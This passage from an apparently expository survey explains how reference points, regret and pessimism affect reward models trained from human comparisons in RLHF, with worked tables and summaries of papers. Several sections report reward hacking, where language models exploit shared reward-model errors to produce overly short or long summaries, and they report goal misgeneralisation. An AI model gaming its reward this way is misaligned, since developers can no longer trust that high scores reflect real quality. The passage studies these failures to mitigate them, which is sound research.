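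The drawback is that each option's score depends on the other options. Suppose a third route opens in the example from Huang and colleagues, worth 130 on w1 and 0 on w2. The best attainable scores become 130 and 90. The top route's largest regret is now 30, the bottom route's is 40, and the third route's is 90. The agent switches from the bottom route to the top because of a route it doesn't take. Adding the third route wouldn't change a status-quo or demonstrator baseline.

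Two recent papers avoid minimax regret for related reasons. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) looks for the best rule for adjusting a patient's treatment over time when the data leave its effects uncertain. It uses maximin partly because regret compares each treatment rule with every other, which would break the method's step-by-step calculation. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another, which is a problem for an agent whose options change. When the third route opened, for instance, the bottom route's largest regret rose from 10 to 40. The paper aims to learn the utility function itself to within a small error, because the result carries over to new options.

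### Regret in training

It makes sense to accept these drawbacks when success means coming close to the best possible result. In *PAGAR*, Zhou and Li (2023) consider an agent that infers a reward function from demonstrations. The function that fits best may not match the task, so they keep every function under which the demonstrations score well enough. They then train an antagonist policy to reach the best attainable score under a given function, and a protagonist policy to keep its shortfall from the antagonist's score small under all the functions they kept.

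In their main argument, a reward function is aligned if high scores on it guarantee success at the task and low scores guarantee failure, with a gap between the two ranges. If some policy has regret smaller than that gap under every function in the set, aligned or not, then so does the protagonist, because it minimises the largest regret. On an aligned function, a policy that falls short of the best score by less than the gap can't be in the failure range, so the protagonist avoids failure without knowing which functions are aligned. The argument holds only if the set contains an aligned function and a single policy does nearly as well as possible on all the functions.

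In their illustration, an agent must visit each of two places with probability at least one half. It succeeds if it picks a certain first action between 50% and about 70% of the time. The best-fitting reward function counts visits to only one of the places. An agent that maximises it always picks that action, reaches the other place less than a quarter of the time, and fails. When the set also includes enough functions that fit less well, minimising regret produces a mixture that succeeds.

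*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies minimax regret to agents that learn the wrong goal because it coincided with the right one in training. In a game called Cheese in the Corner, for example, an agent could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. The two goals require different behavior only in some levels, which the paper calls distinguishing levels. If these are rare, an agent trained on randomly drawn levels loses little by pursuing the wrong goal.

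The remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels to maximise the agent's regret. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the adversary should choose them more often. With one exception, in a game called Keys and Chests, the adversaries chose these levels disproportionately often. In each game, the regret-based methods produced agents with the right goal at some proportions of distinguishing levels where random training failed. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer.

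In these experiments, the index i in the formula runs over levels, and training rewards the right goal on every level. The results are therefore evidence that regret can pick out rare situations in which a mistake matters, but only indirect evidence about agents that are unsure which goal is right. The experiments also illustrate why the adversary maximises regret instead of minimising the agent's score. Some levels have no solution, so every agent scores badly on them. An adversary that minimised the score would keep choosing those levels, and the agent would learn nothing from them. An adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose them, because the best attainable score is as bad as the agent's and the regret is therefore zero.

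## Baselines for reward models learned from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments of a language model's responses and train a second neural network, a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the data are limited, many different reward models can fit them about equally well, and each is a candidate utility function. Their zeros are arbitrary because annotators usually only compare responses, and comparisons don't determine where the zero should be.

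### What a comparison determines

An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses to it, y1 and y2, and marks the better one. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, under which

P(the annotator prefers y2 to y1) = σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. Training fits the function r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

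The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x leaves the fit unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward model has a separate arbitrary zero for each prompt.

The comparisons do fix the unit. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% chance of being preferred into 88%, which would fit the data worse. Gains can therefore be compared across reward models trained on the same comparisons, but levels cannot. Under the conditions of d'Aspremont and Gevers, the sum is then the only legitimate rule.

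### Two reward models and three responses

The table shows two reward models' scores for three responses, K, L and M, and for a fourth, reference response. Each pair of numbers lists model 1 first. The second version of the scores subtracts 5 from every model 1 score and adds 5 to every model 2 score, so both versions fit every comparison equally well.

| Response | First version | Minimum | Second version | Minimum | Gains over the reference | Minimum |
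|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9, −1 | −1 | 4, 4 | 4 | 4, −1 | −1 |
| L | 6, 1 | 1 | 1, 6 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| M | 4, 2 | 2 | −1, 7 | −1 | −1, 2 | −1 |
| Reference | 5, 0 | 0 | 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The mean ranks K first, L second and M third in both versions, with 4, 3.5 and 3 points, and the ranking would be the same for any choice of constants. Using the minimum puts M first in the first version and K first in the second, although the annotators' preferences are the same in both.

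Subtracting each model's score for the reference response gives the same gains whichever version we start from. L then has the highest minimum gain, because it is the only response that both models rank above the reference. But the choice now depends on the reference. It would be K if K were the reference, and M if M were.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers combine several reward models because a language model can learn to exploit the errors of a single one, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining an ensemble. The first takes the mean score, which gives little protection because one model that overestimates a bad response can still raise that response's average score. The second takes the lowest score, which is safe as long as at least one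 model doesn't overestimate. The third takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance across the models.

Both cautious methods depend on the constants. We can't say that a model "overestimates" a single response until someone has fixed a zero. The models' scores for K are 10 points apart in the first version of the table and equal in the second, so a variance penalty would lower K's score heavily in the first version and not at all in the second.

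Eisenstein and colleagues note that if reward models choose different constants, their minimum and median are meaningless. They fix this during training by adding a small penalty on

(r(x, y+) + r(x, y−))²,

where y+ is the response the annotator preferred and y− is the other one. Since the constant is free, training can satisfy this penalty without giving up much accuracy. For a prompt with one recorded comparison, the zero ends up roughly halfway between the two responses. This is an average baseline, and it depends on which responses annotators happened to see. If they compared K with M, the minimum would pick L. If they compared K with L, it would pick K.

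The penalty also applies only to training prompts, so the network has to generalise the convention to new ones. Subtracting the score of a reference response works on any prompt, but someone has to supply the reference.

Some reward models need neither repair because they are trained on labels for single responses, for example as toxic or factually supported, and these labels fix the level. Eisenstein and colleagues used such a model for one of their three tasks, writing summaries consistent with a source document. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and continuing a helpful dialogue. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each five times, varying only the random seed.

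The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they diverged on the responses that training favours. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time in the dialogue and Reddit tasks. Ensembles of five beat single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores worked worse overall than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

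No ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because the members shared some errors. Language models trained on the ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for summary quality. Giving the reward models a common zero can't correct a shared error, because if every model in the set overrates long answers, a long answer is a gain on all of them. Similarly, the guarantee for Taylor's agent fails if the right function is missing from the set.

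### Deciding what is good enough

A developer might want responses that are both helpful and harmless, with a separate reward model for each property. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the aim of producing responses that are good on every property. They call a response good on a property if an annotator would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. They therefore train on

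ln σ(r − r_ref),

summed over the properties. The total is the log-probability that the response is good on all properties at once, provided the judgments on different properties are independent given the prompt and the response.

The curve has a slope of nearly 1 well below the reference, 1/2 at the reference and almost 0 far above it. It therefore rewards a model for repairing poor responses more than for polishing good ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that annotators would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores makes the second response about ten times as likely relative to the first as it was before training, although few people would notice the difference. Training on transformed scores makes it about 1.01 times as likely. (Both figures assume a standard setting for how tightly training holds the model to its starting point.)

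Another of their examples compares two responses on two properties. The first has a 90% probability of being good on each property, while the second has probabilities of 45% and 99%. Both have the same total raw score, but the transformation favors the first by a factor of about 1.8.

This rule's choice depends on where the zero is set, as does that of any rule that transforms the scores nonlinearly. In the table above, the transformed sum picks M from the first version of the raw scores, K from the second, and L from the gains.

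The reference here is closer to a target than to a status quo. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 responses from the initial model and use the 85th percentile of their scores. A refusal scores about zero on harmlessness but far below zero on helpfulness, so perhaps no single response scores zero on both. Taylor's guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires an available option that scores zero on every candidate. If the target is far above anything the model can produce, every response falls on the straight part of the curve, and the method becomes a plain sum again.

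Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on about 86,000 comparisons from Anthropic, using half of them to train the reward models. According to a separate evaluator model, the transformed sum improved both properties together more than the raw sum did, regardless of how close training kept the model to its starting point. The raw sum usually lost on one property or the other, and its results got worse as the model moved further from that starting point.

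### Pessimistic training

Theorists consider every reward function that fits the comparisons well enough, rather than the handful of reward models in an ensemble, and look for the policy with the best worst case across this confidence set. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show why such pessimism can be necessary. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which maximising the best-fitting reward function falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The shortfall of their pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

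In their setting, a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If φ is the average feature list that a policy produces and w is the best-fitting list of weights, the policy's pessimistic score is

(φ − v) · w − f · ‖φ − v‖.

The first term is the estimated gain over a reference vector v. In the second term, f is the size of the confidence set, and the norm ‖·‖ is large in directions that the comparisons cover poorly.

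In their example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparisons between them test only the second feature. If v is zero, the norm includes the untested first feature and grows without limit as a small stabilising constant in the formula shrinks to zero. If v is the second response's feature vector, the shared feature cancels and the norm for the first response is at most 1. Their bound on the shortfall is proportional to this norm for the best policy, so a good choice of v makes the guarantee far stronger. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

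Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting v doesn't change the resulting policy. This is true if the policy maximises the estimated reward, but v also appears inside the norm, so it can change the pessimistic choice. With a stabilising constant of 0.01, f equal to 1, and an estimated advantage of 0.5 for the first response, the two responses' norms are 10.05 and 10 when v is zero. The norms nearly cancel, so the first response wins. With the second response as the reference, the first scores 0.5 − 0.995 = −0.495 and the second scores 0. The second now wins because the pessimistic rule again keeps the reference response unless the evidence against it is strong enough.

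Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Their confidence set R contains every reward function whose fit to the comparisons comes close to the best. They choose the policy that maximises

min over r in R of [expected r under the policy − expected r under μ_ref],

where μ_ref is a reference distribution over trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions. They subtract the second term because the comparisons limit the uncertainty about differences between trajectories but not about the reward of a single trajectory. If the constants could take any value, every policy's worst case without this term would be infinitely bad, and the rule could not rank policies at all.

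The subtraction restores Taylor's guarantee. If R contains the right reward function, the chosen policy does at least as well as the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting μ_ref to one of the distributions that produced the compared trajectories, so that the policy does at least as well as that part of the data. The exact calculation is hard in general, so they suggest an approximation. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the reference policy for the same reason.

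Subtracting a reference can be useful even when the zero of the reward scale is known. Zhan and colleagues point to earlier work by Cheng and others, in which the agent observes rewards directly. Cheng's group subtracted a reference policy's value because it made the result more robust.

### How the baseline becomes an imitation loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turn a similar rule into something a developer can run on a language model. Their policy π maximises the lowest value, over reward functions r, of

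η · (E[r(x, a)] − E[r(x, a0)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)) + L(r).

Here a is a response from π, and a0 is a response from a baseline policy. KL(π, π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the initial model π_ref. L(r) is the loss of r on the recorded comparisons and is large when r fits them badly. It replaces a confidence set, because it penalizes an adversary who picks a reward function that contradicts the data. η and β are positive weights.

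In this form, every change to the policy requires a new search for the worst reward function. Liu and colleagues remove the search in five steps:

1. Swap the order, so that the reward function comes first and the policy responds to it. A minimax theorem permits this under some conditions on the set of reward functions.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · e^(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For this policy, E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π_r, π_ref) equals the average of β · ln Z(x) over the prompts.
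3. It remains to choose the r that minimises η · E[β · ln Z(x) − r(x, a0)] + L(r).
4. Solving the formula in step 2 for the reward gives r(x, a0) = β · ln(π_r(a0|x)/π_ref(a0|x)) + β · ln Z(x).
5. Substitute this into step 3. The two terms with Z(x) cancel, which leaves −β · ln π_r(a0|x) + β · ln π_ref(a0|x). The last part doesn't depend on r, so it can go.

The same substitution works in L(r), where Z(x) cancels because L uses only differences within a prompt. The developer can now train the language model directly by minimising

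ηβ · E[−ln π(a0|x)] + L(β · ln(π/π_ref)).

The first term is an imitation loss, the ordinary loss for training a model to copy examples. It falls as the model gives a higher probability to the baseline's responses. Subtracting the baseline therefore trains the model to imitate the baseline policy, with a strength set by ηβ. The second term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

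The baseline also cancels the Bradley-Terry constant, C(x). Adding C(x) to every reward for a prompt raises β · ln Z(x) and r(x, a0) by the same amount, so step 3 does not change.

### Preferred responses or the initial model's responses

Liu and colleagues mention two possible baselines. One is the responses that annotators preferred, which resemble a demonstrator's behavior. The other is the initial model's responses, which are closer to the status quo because users would get them if training stopped.

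In one of their examples, three responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the initial model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The data consist of one comparison, in which the annotator preferred a to b. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but does not determine how to divide the remaining probability between a and c, so it can end at 50% for each. The imitation loss, with the preferred response as the baseline, moves all the probability to a.

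With the initial model as the baseline, the combined loss keeps c at exactly 10%, because no comparison involves c and the imitation loss alone determines its share. If β is 1 and η is 0.005, a gets 89.8% and b gets 0.2%.

| Training | Probability of a, b, c | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (the initial model) | 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.675 |
| DPO, one possible result | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.5 |
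| Baseline of preferred responses | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
| Baseline of the initial model | 89.8%, 0.2%, 10% | 0.899 |

The preferred response wins here because it happens to be the best of the three. An annotator who sees two bad responses still has to prefer one, and the imitation loss trains the model to copy it. Using the initial model's responses as the baseline avoids this, but they may be unlike any in the comparisons. Liu and colleagues' theory requires the data to cover the baseline, which preferred responses satisfy because they come from the data.

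In their main experiments, they used preferred responses. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, with η set to 0.005. The table compares the results with the initial models and with plain DPO. GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figure is the share of answers that a version of GPT-4 preferred to its own, corrected for length.

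| Model and test | Initial model | DPO | DPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

The imitation loss helped every time, but most of the gains were small. On 150 test prompts for each model, GPT-4 favoured the version with the imitation loss over plain DPO by 56% to 44% for Mistral and 54% to 46% for Gemma. Margins this small often arise by chance with 150 prompts. Liu and colleagues also report that plain DPO made the preferred responses steadily less probable during training, and that the imitation loss reduced this decline. That result is less surprising, because the imitation loss directly trains the model to make those responses more probable. None of these experiments compared different baselines.

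### Keeping the baseline and dropping the leash

Liu and colleagues set the baseline policy's reward to zero in their objective and use a KL term to penalise any movement away from the initial model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep the zero baseline but drop the KL term. They argue that a worst-case reward function already makes training cautious, and that the KL penalty rules out good policies merely because they differ from the data.

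Their method, PET, changes the reward model instead of the language model. It repeats a cycle:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from a base model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower the score of the kept responses relative to those of a reference policy, while still fitting the comparisons.

The reference policy is usually a model trained to reproduce the responses in the dataset. If an overrated response has little support in the comparisons, the reward model can give it a lower score without fitting the data much worse. Once the cycle ends, a developer can train a language model on the reward model with no KL penalty.

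On the Reddit summarisation task, choosing the best of several samples with the adjusted reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A language model trained on the adjusted rewards moved far from the data but still performed about as well as, or better than, DPO and the method of Liu and colleagues. On a film-review task where the true reward was known, it scored significantly higher than the alternatives. These results suggest that training doesn't always need to keep the model close to the data, but they come from two narrow tasks with well-studied datasets.

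In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead keep the trained model close to the initial model without setting a zero point for reward. They train a reward model whose internal representation of a response retains little except what predicts human preferences. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model's errors were far from the initial model's responses in this representation, so the researchers penalise that distance during training. They also count how many responses are statistical outliers, which developers can use as a warning sign and a reason to stop training early.

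This penalty needs no baseline score because adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the distance between representations. But it penalizes a response far from the initial model's whether that response is much worse or much better, whereas a maximin agent that works with gains avoids only losses. Miao and colleagues argue that their penalty is equivalent to pessimistic training within the representation, so the two approaches may be more similar than they look.

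Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) need no baseline in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* because they study a single reward function with a KL penalty. The best policy has the form in step 2 above, so adding a constant to the reward for each prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and leaves the policy unchanged. They prove that if the training prompts cover the relevant features well enough, the policy's shortfall on new prompts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of training prompts. They assume the true rewards are available, which removes the uncertainty that pessimism is meant to handle.

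The constant therefore matters when a developer takes the minimum across reward models, penalises their disagreement or applies a nonlinear transformation to their scores, but not when the developer uses a single reward model with a KL penalty or the mean of an ensemble.

### Reward models for several groups of users

A developer could also train a separate reward model on each user group's comparisons. The models would then represent different people's preferences rather than guesses about one correct function, but each would still have its own constant for every prompt.

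Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sign test checks whether a group's annotators choose a response over the reference more than half the time. They do if the gain is positive, while a gain of zero means that a typical annotator from the group is equally likely to choose either. If the two models in the earlier table belong to two groups, the gains over the reference translate as follows.

| Response | Group 1 prefers it to the reference | Group 2 prefers it to the reference |
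|---|---|---|
| K | 98% | 27% |
| L | 73% | 73% |
| M | 27% | 88% |

Only L passes the sign test.

The unit is harder to interpret than the zero. A score of 4 for K in the first group shows that its annotators almost always choose K, but they may not care much about it. If everyone in one group slightly prefers a response, while another group is split but feels strongly, the first group's reward model will show the larger gain. A developer who takes the lowest gain across groups is comparing degrees of agreement, like the planner who knew how many people preferred a policy but not by how much.

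The choice of baseline also determines which group can block a change. If the initial model already answers with K and the developer uses that answer as the baseline, L counts as a loss of 3 for the first group and a gain of 2 for the second. The second group would choose L over K 88% of the time, but the maximin rule keeps K because the first group would choose L only 5% of the time. Using the initial model as the baseline therefore protects whichever group it already serves well. Sen made the same objection to bargaining from the status quo.
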